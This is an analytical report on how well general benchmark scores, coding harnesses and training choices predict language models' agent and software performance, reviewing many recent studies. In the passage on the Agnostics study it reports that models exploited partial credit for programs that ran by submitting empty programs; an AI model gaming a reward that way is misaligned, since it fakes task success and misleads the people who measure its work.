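The most pessimistic evidence on whether general scores predict agent work comes from *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether a developer could tell early on that a model would become a good agent. The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which people can use as an agent. For 12 models, *APTBench* compared the base versions' published scores on general tests with the instruct versions' published scores on agent tests. The general tests included MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and EvalPlus (short programs). The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and a simulation of customer service.

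The correlations between general and agent tests were weak and mostly negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 were spread over 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 both scored above 92, but all three scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

These correlations are weak evidence about how abstract reasoning relates to software work, mainly because they cover only 12 models. With so few, an observed correlation of -0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.7 to 0.4. Some models also lacked scores on some tests.

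Range restriction makes this worse, because most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their SWE-bench Verified scores ran from about 20 to over 60. In the simple model of general and specific ability, a narrow range of general ability can cut a correlation from 0.73 to 0.14. Range restriction can't make a correlation negative by itself, but if the true correlation were 0.14, a sample of 12 models would give a negative one about one time in three. The many negative correlations aren't independent confirmations, because the same few models appear in all of them.

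The comparison also mixes two stages of training. A weak correlation could mean that general ability matters little for agents, or that developers differ a lot in how well they train agents after the base model is finished. MMLU and GSM8K test knowledge and school arithmetic, which are very different from the abstract reasoning in ARC-AGI.

Qin and colleagues built a replacement test by cutting successful agent runs into short questions. Some questions show the model an issue and the steps so far and ask it to choose the next step. Others ask it to pick the faulty piece of code from four options or the patch that fixes the bug. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores than scores on the general tests did. However, the comparison covers at most eight models, because the developers of the others haven't released their base versions. The correlation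 also improved when the researchers dropped questions with very long prompts, which could make it look stronger than it is.

GLM-4.5 scored zero at writing the next command exactly, although its instruct version is among the best of the 12 models at repairing real repositories. It averaged 40.3% on the software questions, below the 41.9% of the smaller GLM-4.5-Air. Without the two kinds of question that depend on long runs, GLM-4.5 leads by 48.1% to 44.6%. Its zero probably comes more from a problem with long prompts or output format than from an inability to use tools.

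The models' ranking also changes with the type of question. Kimi K2 picked the correct patch 66% of the time, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-V3 and 35% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Seed-OSS was best at choosing the next step, with 61%. Even when given the right file, no model found the faulty code more than 34% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. So these models have trouble finding code even when they don't have to search a repository.

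### Understanding code and changing it

SWE-Compass allows a comparison between something like reasoning and repository repairs, using the same models and harness. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 tasks of eight types, drawn from real changes to public codebases. Most types require the model to change code and run it. The exception is code understanding, the closest thing in the benchmark to a reasoning test, in which the model answers questions about a change and a language model marks the answers against a checklist.

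In the SWE-Agent harness, the rank correlation of bug fixing is 0.70 with code understanding and 0.93 with writing new features. Claude Sonnet 4 leads on both code understanding and bug fixing. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks fourth at understanding code but eighth at fixing bugs, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B ranks sixth at understanding code and second at fixing bugs.

The difference between 0.70 and 0.93 fits the idea that explaining code and changing it are partly separate skills. But the grading also differs, because tests check the bug fixes and a language model marks the explanations. Five of the ten bug-fixing scores lie between 12.2% and 13.5%, so the order in the middle is mostly chance. A correlation of 0.70 would still be high enough to rule out the weakest models.

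### How much the harness changes the result

Xu and colleagues ran five of their models in both SWE-Agent and Claude Code. The models ranked in the same order each time, but the gaps between them changed a lot. Qwen3-Coder-480B led the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B by 6.5 points in SWE-Agent and by 0.3 in Claude Code. In Claude Code, the smaller model was better at adding features and at refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

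LoLBench shows a larger gap between harnesses. Opus 5 solved 8 of the 25 Python tasks (32.0%) in Claude Code and 2 (8.0%) in OpenCode. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The order reversed on the seven C and C++ tasks, where Opus solved one (14.3%) in OpenCode and none in Claude Code. Across all 75 non-Python tasks, it solved 8 in OpenCode and 6 in Claude Code, a difference well within chance.

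The Python gap is still plausible because the share of new tests that passed was also higher in Claude Code (78.5%) than in OpenCode (51.7%). The evidence does not show that a C++ team should use OpenCode.

Across the benchmark, section completion rates varied more by model than by harness. Peng and colleagues compared the four models that ran in all five harnesses, which leaves out Opus and Sol. The spread of completion rates, as a percentage of their average, was 62% across models and 24% across harnesses. Of the four, Kimi K3 completed the most sections in every harness and MiniMax M3 the fewest. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked between them, never more than 2.3 points apart, and their order depended on the harness.

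The harness matters more for cost than for the number of tasks solved. Opus solved 14 tasks in each harness, but the average attempt cost $15.30 in Claude Code and $43.60 in mini-SWE-agent, or about $109 and $311 per solved task. Kimi K3 in Claude Code cost slightly more per attempt than Opus and solved only four tasks, at about $420 each, so choosing it for such hard tasks wouldn't save money.

### Separate scores for the model and the harness

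If the model and the harness each contribute something of their own, it should be possible to estimate the two contributions separately. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this with a formula much like Epoch AI's. The probability that model *m* in harness *s* solves task *j* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}$$

where θ*ₘ* is the model's ability, θ*ₛ* is the harness's ability and β*ⱼ* is the task's difficulty. Leaderboards rarely include the same pairs of model and harness, but they often share models or harnesses, so this method can link them.

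Suppose a task has difficulty 1 and two models have abilities of 1.5 and 1. With a good harness, which adds 0.5, the models solve the task 73% and 62% of the time. With a poor one, which subtracts 0.5, they solve it 50% and 38% of the time. The formula adds the same amount to both models for a given harness, so it rules out any real change in their order from one harness to another.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on model-harness pairs that it hadn't been fitted to, though the model and the harness had each appeared in other pairs. They measured how often it gave a success a higher probability than a failure, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect formula scores 1. It scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A standard version fitted to all the results, including those for the held-out pairs, scored 0.949 and 0.935.

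The results are good evidence that adding the two abilities works as a rough approximation, but they don't show that the formula orders close rivals correctly. A baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task scored 0.852 and 0.839, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In a related test on 30 unseen pairs, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. For a task that an agent solves half the time, an error of that size moves the prediction by about 19 percentage points, more than the gap between most leading models.

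LoLBench also has results that don't fit the formula well. In Codex, GLM-5.2 passed 32.0% of the new tests and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 18.1%, but in PI, GLM passed 17.0% and DeepSeek 28.0%. The measure may explain some of this, because it gives more weight to tasks with many tests, and GLM completed more sections than DeepSeek in both harnesses. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised harnesses. A model trained in its maker's own coding agent would then lose more performance than its rivals when a buyer moved it to another agent.

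## Why rankings diverge: evidence from training

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on the general index, but Opus is far ahead on LoLBench. A score table can't explain that gap, because it doesn't show how the developers trained the models. Training experiments partly explain it, since the researchers know what a model practised and can test it on other tasks before and after training.

### One ability or many

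Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and in the "contingent" one, they have separate abilities that developers pay to raise. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained to predict the next word of web text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

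In the deep world, training on software that really improves a model should also improve its mathematics, and no developer could build a model that is excellent at one and mediocre at the other. In the contingent world, a model gets better at mathematics only if its developer devotes training to mathematics.

Score tables look alike in both worlds because the developers that spend the most overall can spend the most on every ability. Suppose that four developers spend 1, 2, 4 and 8 units on training, and that each doubling of the money behind an ability adds 10 points to a score. In the deep world, all the money goes into one ability, and the models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on both mathematics and software. In the contingent world, each developer splits its money evenly between mathematics and software, and the models score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on both. In both worlds, ρ is 1 and one factor explains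 all the variation in scores.

The difference appears only when a developer splits its money unevenly. If the third developer spends 3 units on software and 1 on mathematics, its model scores 56 on software and 40 on mathematics. That puts it 16 points ahead of the second model on software but level with it on mathematics.

Burnham thinks something like this happened with Claude. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models are not exceptional there. He therefore reads the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but developers could be buying that data even if training generalises very well.

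He also proposes a direct test: finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained on and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because they don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones aren't a fair sample.

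### Transfer from office work and puzzles

Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

The best evidence for a shared ability comes from Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful runs by Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out office tasks and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

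Chance is unlikely to explain the software gain. Of the 731 repository tasks, the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed. The net gain was about 42, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, gains and losses would be roughly equal.

The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its repository runs, up from 37.5% before training, and its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. These habits would help with almost any long task.

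Ritchie and colleagues studied one model in one training run and didn't compare office training with the same amount of software training. They work at Surge AI, which built the tasks and has a commercial interest in showing that such data are valuable. Some of the gain may come from imitating Kimi's general way of working rather than from reinforcement learning.

Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose reinforcement learning used only constraint-satisfaction puzzles, in which an answer has to obey several rules at once. This training improved its results on hard mathematics benchmarks, even though it included no mathematics problems. The model's original training text presumably contained plenty of mathematics, so the puzzles may have taught it to use what it already knew.

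Transfer between closely related tasks is less informative. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on some tasks in a category of reasoning improved on a held-out task from the same category, for every category tested. This could happen whether models have one general ability or several separate ones, since a separate ability could easily cover a whole category.

A shared ability helps explain why a much weaker model rarely overtakes a much stronger one on a new task family, but it can't reverse a ranking by itself. If models differed only in this ability, every change of order would have to come from chance, the harness or the output format. That is plausible for many small changes, such as the different third-placed models when Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 inserted logging statements, but not for Qwen3-235B-Thinking's 23-point deficit in Rust or Opus's lead over Sol in every harness.

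### Code and mathematics compete for training data

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether training on code makes a model better at mathematics. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of text and trained models from scratch on the full mixture, the mixture without code, and the mixture without mathematics. When they removed one kind of text, they used more of all the others to keep the total the same.

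The model trained on code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, on average, than the one that wasn't, and the gap was mostly on harder tests. It did about as well on school arithmetic (+0.4%), but scored 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench. These appear to be relative differences, so on a very hard test, where scores are low, missing a few more problems can produce a large percentage drop.

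Training on mathematics data raised scores on Codeforces contest problems by 37.11% and on LiveCodeBench by 11.26%, but lowered scores on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code, by 17.30%.

The experiment shows that a developer with a fixed budget gains programming skill partly by giving up mathematical skill, which is close to the contingent world. It doesn't show that code damages mathematical ability, because removing code leaves room for more of everything else, including mathematics. If code made up a fifth of the mixture, there would be room for 25% more of the rest. The gain in contest programming fits the contingent world less well, because there the mathematics data improved a skill in another family.

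Earlier studies found that code improves reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those studies counted text mixing code with explanation as code. In their own study, they put such text in a separate category and kept it in the mixture when they removed code, so their result applies only to standalone programs.

The choice of mathematics text also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise text organised like code, used it to pick out well-structured mathematics, and substituted this for some of the ordinary mathematics text. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, while programming scores fell by about 1%. The choice of text could therefore change how two developers rank on mathematics but not on programming, even if both spend the same amount on mathematics and code.

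### Skills that developers can train separately

Targeted training can raise a model's skill in a particular programming language. JavaScript makes up 17.04% of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, while R makes up 0.35% and Fortran 0.07%. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that works for almost any language. It runs each program on test inputs and compares the printed output with the correct answer, so the same checker can be used for every language. To add a language, a user writes a few lines specifying how to install and run it.

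Researchers trained models separately in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, mainly on 5,369 contest problems. The reward was all or nothing. When they tried giving credit for programs that ran but printed the wrong answer, models tended to exploit it, for example by submitting empty programs. One model began learning from a success rate of only 0.09%. After training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as other open-weight models with 16 to 70 billion.

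The model may also have become better at solving problems, but a model whose programs almost never work in a language mostly needs to learn that language. If so, a poor rank in a rare language partly reflects a lack of practice that a developer could provide fairly easily.

Training on software tasks can raise scores across a family of benchmarks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code with one pass over 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of them in real repositories. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the change broke any existing behaviour.

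After training, scores rose on all six external benchmarks. The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro (60.1% to 64.8%) and the largest on SWE-Marathon, where the model went from one of 20 tasks solved to five. DeepSWE rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and Terminal-Bench 4 from zero to 7.6%. Before training, the median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests of the requested behaviour. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, conclude that the model mainly learned to finish work properly, since it already had most of the technical knowledge. None of the six benchmarks tests mathematics, so it is unclear whether the gains extend beyond software.

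Gains this large could easily reorder models of similar general strength, so differences in training are a good explanation for ranking reversals that follow a developer's priorities. The clearest case is OpenReasoning-Nemotron, whose performance collapses outside Python. Claude's persistent advantage in software is probably another. Opus's lead over Sol would fit this explanation if Anthropic trained more on large codebases, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

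Separate training is a poor explanation for ranking reversals between similar tests. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of four models on the 2025 USAMO but last of the same four on the IMO, and it is hard to see why a developer would train for one olympiad and not the other.

### Whether mathematics training costs agent ability

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li et al., 2026) found that models with similar mathematics scores can differ a lot in the skills an agent needs. Its planning score measures whether a model can choose the next step in a partly solved problem. Its feedback score covers judging a solution, finding the first error and suggesting a repair. Its action score covers single operations such as a calculation or a translation into Lean.

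| Model | AIME 2025 | Planning | Feedback | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 48.3 | 80.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5 | 28.7 | 21.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.0 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 53.7 |

Models' scores on AIME 2025 have a rank correlation of 0.65 with their scores for action, 0.34 with feedback and about zero with planning. Llama 4 Maverick is the best at planning, although it is poor at competition mathematics. Kuang and colleagues suggest that specialised mathematics training may somewhat weaken agent skills.

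The evidence for that suggestion is weak. All the tasks are mathematical, and no model uses tools or works in a changing environment. Some of the low scores look like formatting failures. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solves 85.9% of the problems in MATH but only 6.0% of those in the plain calculation task, and weak arithmetic can hardly be the cause. When asked whether a solution was correct, every model scored between 44% and 57%, where random guessing would get 50%. GLM-4.7, the paper's main example of a strong mathematics model with poor agent skills, is also on the paper's list of general models.

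Their most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-Math-V2, which specialises in mathematics, calculates about as well as the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2 (83.1% against 84.7%). But it scores only 13.6% at writing a full solution plan, where V3.2 scores 76.1%, and 34.6% at locating errors, where V3.2 scores 60.5%. Specialisation may have weakened these skills, or the specialist may have ignored the requested output format.

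A cleaner test is to measure a model's other skills before and after training it on mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reported that some models improved in other areas after such training, while others got worse.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the experiment on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. One copy of each model was trained with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another learned to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model. A further copy of Qwen3-14B also practised 5,000 coding problems. ACPBench tests planning, and ToolUse tests whether a model can call tools correctly. All scores are percentages.

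| Model and training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ACPBench | ToolUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 14.0 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen, maths reinforcement | 25.2 | 35.3 | 66.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, maths and code reinforcement | 31.4 | 36.7 | 72.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen, maths imitation | 48.7 | 18.8 | 61.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemma, before | 17.4 | 30.5 | 69.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemma, maths reinforcement | 21.8 | 30.8 | 65.0 | 52.6 |
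| Gemma, maths imitation | 23.9 | 8.9 | 49.6 | 9.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics does not consistently harm agent skills, at least in two small models, Qwen and Gemma. The four versions of Qwen rank in exactly the opposite order on AIME 2025 and ToolUse (ρ = -1), but training on the same mathematics problems raised Gemma's ToolUse score by 9 points. In both models, the planning scores moved in the opposite direction to the ToolUse scores.

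Imitation lowered scores much more, though part of the drop may come from the length of the models' replies. The models learned from long solutions, and ToolUse cuts off replies at 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the limit on AIME. Both imitation models also scored zero on a science test with the same 4,096-token limit.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating a model as having a library of strategies. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model uses each one. In an idealised version of their theory, the model keeps only the strategies that training favours, in their original proportions, so its chance of choosing one that works on a new task becomes

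$$\frac{P(\text{favoured and works})}{P(\text{favoured})}$$

Suppose a model attempts a tool-use task by reasoning without tools 50% of the time, planning and then calling a tool 30% of the time, and calling a tool immediately 20% of the time. Only planning first works, so the model succeeds 30% of the time. If mathematics training removes the third strategy and keeps the other two in the same proportion, success rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. If training leaves only reasoning without tools, success falls to zero. A model that started with a different mix would change by a different amount, which would explain why Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions.

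The paper's analysis of Qwen's solutions to 240 questions fits this reasonably well. The average number of distinct strategies in up to 16 attempts per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that never appeared in the original model's attempts at the same question. These could be rare strategies that training made common, or new ones.

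The amount of training probably matters too. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained models on one of three subjects (multiple-choice questions about code, school arithmetic or common sense) and tested them on the other two. Scores on the other two began to fall when the models' written reasoning started getting shorter, and kept falling as training continued. The study was small and its tasks narrow, but training too long on one subject could plausibly create the trade-off that Kuang and colleagues suspect.

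### Leaked tests and popular benchmarks

A ranking can also change without any change in ability, because of contamination (leaked test questions). If a model can solve a share *p* of the tasks unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,p$$

A model that would solve 52% of the tasks unaided scores 56.8% if it has memorised a tenth of them, which puts it ahead of a better model that scores 55% without memorising any. The same amount of memorisation adds only one point for a model that would solve 90% unaided. Contamination therefore raises weaker models' scores most and narrows the gaps between scores near the top.

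Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Scores usually drop when a new benchmark replaces an old one. The new test may be more difficult, or leaks may have inflated scores on the old one, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

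In Multi-LCB, scores drop suddenly around training cutoffs, which suggests some memorisation. Memorisation seems less likely to explain the gains from training Kimi K2.7 Code. Mehta and colleagues checked every training task against the six benchmarks and found no overlap, and four of the benchmarks came out after they had collected the tasks. Scores on those four rose by between 7.6 and 20 points.

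A developer can also optimise for a popular benchmark without leaked test data, by training on many tasks in the same style. Some of that improvement is real, but it may be narrower than one would expect from the benchmark's name. In the Kimi experiment, the training tasks had the same format as SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. If the model had mostly learned the format, its scores on those two should have risen the most. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 did rise by 14.6 points, but its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose the least of the six benchmarks.

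Contamination could well explain DeepSeek-R1's fall between the two olympiads, since that version came out after the first olympiad. It may also help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 tied on MATH 500, an old and widely copied set of problems, but were far apart on a ProofGrid proof task.

Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the largest reversals. If leaks caused Qwen3-235B-Thinking's fall from 74.0% in Python to 47.7% in Rust, the model must have memorised Python answers to about half of the problems, which had been public for only a few months when Alibaba released the model. Leaks are also unlikely to explain Claude Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in Hong's tests, because those tasks came from the everyday work of a research group's staff.

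## Predicting performance on a new task and choosing a model

Buyers usually can't find out how a developer trained a model, so they have to judge it by its scores. To measure predictive validity, or how well those scores predict performance on new tasks, researchers hide some of a model's results, predict them from the rest and compare the predictions with the real results.

Buyers have two questions about a new task, which *Litmus (Re)Agent*, a 2026 paper on forecasting how models perform in different languages, phrases as "What score should I expect?" and "Which model is likely to be best?" A method can predict scores well and still be poor at picking the best model. Suppose two models would score 70% and 66% on a new task, and the prediction for each is off by 4 points on average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the predictions will rank the models in the wrong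 order about 29% of the time. If the true gap were 15 points, this would happen about 2% of the time. Real predictions may get the order right somewhat more often, because a task that is harder than expected lowers both scores without changing their order.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. In its dataset, WILD, 65 models answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including school science, competition maths, short programs and finance.

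Their formula, a multidimensional item response model, works like the four-ability version of Epoch AI's index but gives each question, instead of each benchmark, its own difficulty. The probability that model *m* answers question *x* correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_x\left(\theta_m + \sum_k K_{xk}\,\theta_{mk} - \delta_x\right)}}$$

where θ*ₘ* is the model's general ability, the θ*ₘₖ* are its further abilities, *K* is how much the question depends on each of those, δ is the question's difficulty and α is its slope. The main version has a general ability and two further ones.

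Suppose two models both have a general ability of 1, and a question has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. If the question depends only on general ability, each model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If it also depends fully on a further ability, on which the models have 0.8 and -0.8, their chances are 69% and 31%. The formula can therefore rank the same models differently on different tasks, which a formula with only one ability can't do.

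Krumdick and colleagues fitted the formula to 55 models, treated the other ten as new, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Each new model answered a few questions. After every answer, a program updated its estimate of the model's abilities and picked the next question to reduce as much as possible the uncertainty about its performance on the tasks to be predicted. The most useful questions are usually those the model has about an even chance of answering correctly, since a near-certain success or failure adds little information.

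After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 tasks that the new model had not attempted were off by less than 7 points on average. After 128 questions, the average error was below 6 points. Part of that error is unavoidable because each real score came from only 128 questions. If a model would get 70% in the long run, its score on 128 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfect prediction of its long-run accuracy would be off by about 3 points on average.

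The extra abilities help only when there are enough answers to estimate them. With 16 questions, a formula with a single ability did about as well overall as the multidimensional one, though it was better on a reading-comprehension test and worse on competition maths. With 128 questions, the multidimensional formula had the lower error on every task. Choosing questions partly by how few tokens they used reduced the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

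These results are less useful to a buyer than they look, mainly because the 112 tasks were new only to the model being predicted. The formula got the difficulty of each question from the answers of the other 55 models, and a company's own task has no such earlier answers to draw on. WILD also consists mostly of short tasks with clear answers, so it covers neither proofs nor long repository work.

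Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, from their main analysis, so it doesn't cover today's leading models. In a small check on 16 tasks, they found no significant loss of accuracy when Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned, but one model is weak evidence about the rest.

The study measures errors in the predicted scores but doesn't test whether the predictions rank models with similar scores correctly. By the same arithmetic as before, an average error of 7 points would put two models that are 5 points apart in the wrong order about a third of the time.

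### Rating what each question demands

A method that needs no earlier results for a task would suit buyers better. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics. Each rates how much a question demands a particular ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

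They then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning solves about half of the questions that require level 4. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K (school arithmetic) require only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and the model gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad set, require levels of about 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right.

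The same approach helps explain why two "reasoning" tests can rank models differently. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. The distilled model scores about 60% on both, but a model with more knowledge and weaker reasoning would probably do better on GPQA than on OlymMATH.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that turns a question's ratings into a probability of success. On the scale that Ge and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, the predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of training. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks.

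This is good evidence that the ratings can predict which questions a particular model will get right, even on an unfamiliar task, but not that they can rank models of similar ability. Like Ge and colleagues' formula, the predictor can score well just by identifying hard questions, which doesn't help in choosing between two models. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for mathematics, with 41 models and 35 narrow abilities. Its formula scored 0.77 to 0.86 when moved from one maths benchmark to another, but that score is also for predicting results on single questions, not for ranking models.

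The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, argues that a one-number index such as Epoch AI's has limited predictive power. One of its reasons, which seems right, is that factor analysis can't find an ability that every model in a table has, or that every model lacks, because that ability doesn't separate the models. A buyer whose task needs an ability that all current models lack would therefore get no warning from a general index.

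The team also argues, less convincingly, that it is inconsistent to say models have only one to three abilities while calling their performance jagged. Factor counts describe how models differ from one another, and one factor can explain most of those differences even if every model is much better at some tasks than at others. The scales also need new data, since the 15 models stop at OpenAI's o1 and the team says much more powerful models and agents have come out since.

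Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their makers say they test, and found that most do so poorly. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to measure medical calculation but depends heavily on careful reading of the patient's notes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that, after allowing for general capability, commonsense benchmarks unevenly predict performance on tasks that should need common sense. A buyer should therefore look at a benchmark's questions before relying on its name.

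### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

Running one model through a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result from 100 cheap questions that each take a single reply. They had scores for 14 models on 19 cheap benchmarks and four agent benchmarks, with all the agents running in OpenHands.

To predict a model's score, they left that model out and used the other 13 to find the questions that best tracked the agent scores. They then fitted a weighted sum of the answers to those questions and applied it to the model they had left out. They used a second formula to predict which of two models would do better. In the table, GAIA is a set of research questions that often need web browsing, and SWT-bench asks agents to write tests that expose a bug.

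| Agent benchmark | Average score error (points) | ρ, predicted and real order | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 78.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85.4 |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90.1 |

PACE has its smallest score error on SWE-bench Verified but ranks the models least accurately there, probably because their scores are close together. The errors and correlations imply that the 14 models' scores have a standard deviation of roughly 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10 points on SWT-bench. An error of 2 points is enough to reorder the models on SWE-bench Verified, while an error of 5 points often leaves their order on SWT-bench unchanged.

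Using 500 questions instead of 100 raised the share of model pairs ranked in the right order from 84% to 89%, averaged over the four benchmarks, but reduced the score error only from 3.8 to 3.4 points. Extra questions are therefore worth more to a buyer who wants to rank models than to one who wants a rough score. Even 500 questions cost little, as Song and colleagues estimate that PACE costs about a hundredth as much as getting equally good predictions by running a sample of the agent tasks.

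These predictions are much better than one would expect from *APTBench*, where general tests correlated weakly and mostly negatively with agent scores. The main difference is that Song and colleagues chose their questions using other models' agent scores.

That also makes the method fragile. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 questions came from two picture-based benchmarks, although the agent's task involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions barely distinguish between them. The picture questions probably work because, among the developers in this group, how well their models repaired software was linked, positively or negatively, to how well their models handled pictures. That link might not hold for a new developer with other priorities, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models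 unlike the 14 they used.

### How often the predicted order is right

The best evidence on how models rank comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The paper hid some of each model's scores and predicted them with a formula that gives each model an overall level and two other numbers. The median error of these predictions was 4.6 points.

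A few scores are enough for this prediction. With only GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the median error was 3.9 points. That is a little optimistic, because these five benchmarks were chosen using the same table. In a stricter test, scores for 27 models were predicted using only older models and five scores from the model being predicted, and the median error was 4.8 points.

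They also checked how often the completed table put two models in the right order on a benchmark.

| True gap between the models | Pairs | In the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 589,830 | 83.8 |
| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0 |
| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1 |

Subtracting the last row from the first gives the pairs less than 5 points apart. About 56% of them were in the right order, only slightly better than chance. This figure is rough because the percentages are medians over benchmarks, but nearly all the success clearly comes from pairs that are easy to tell apart.

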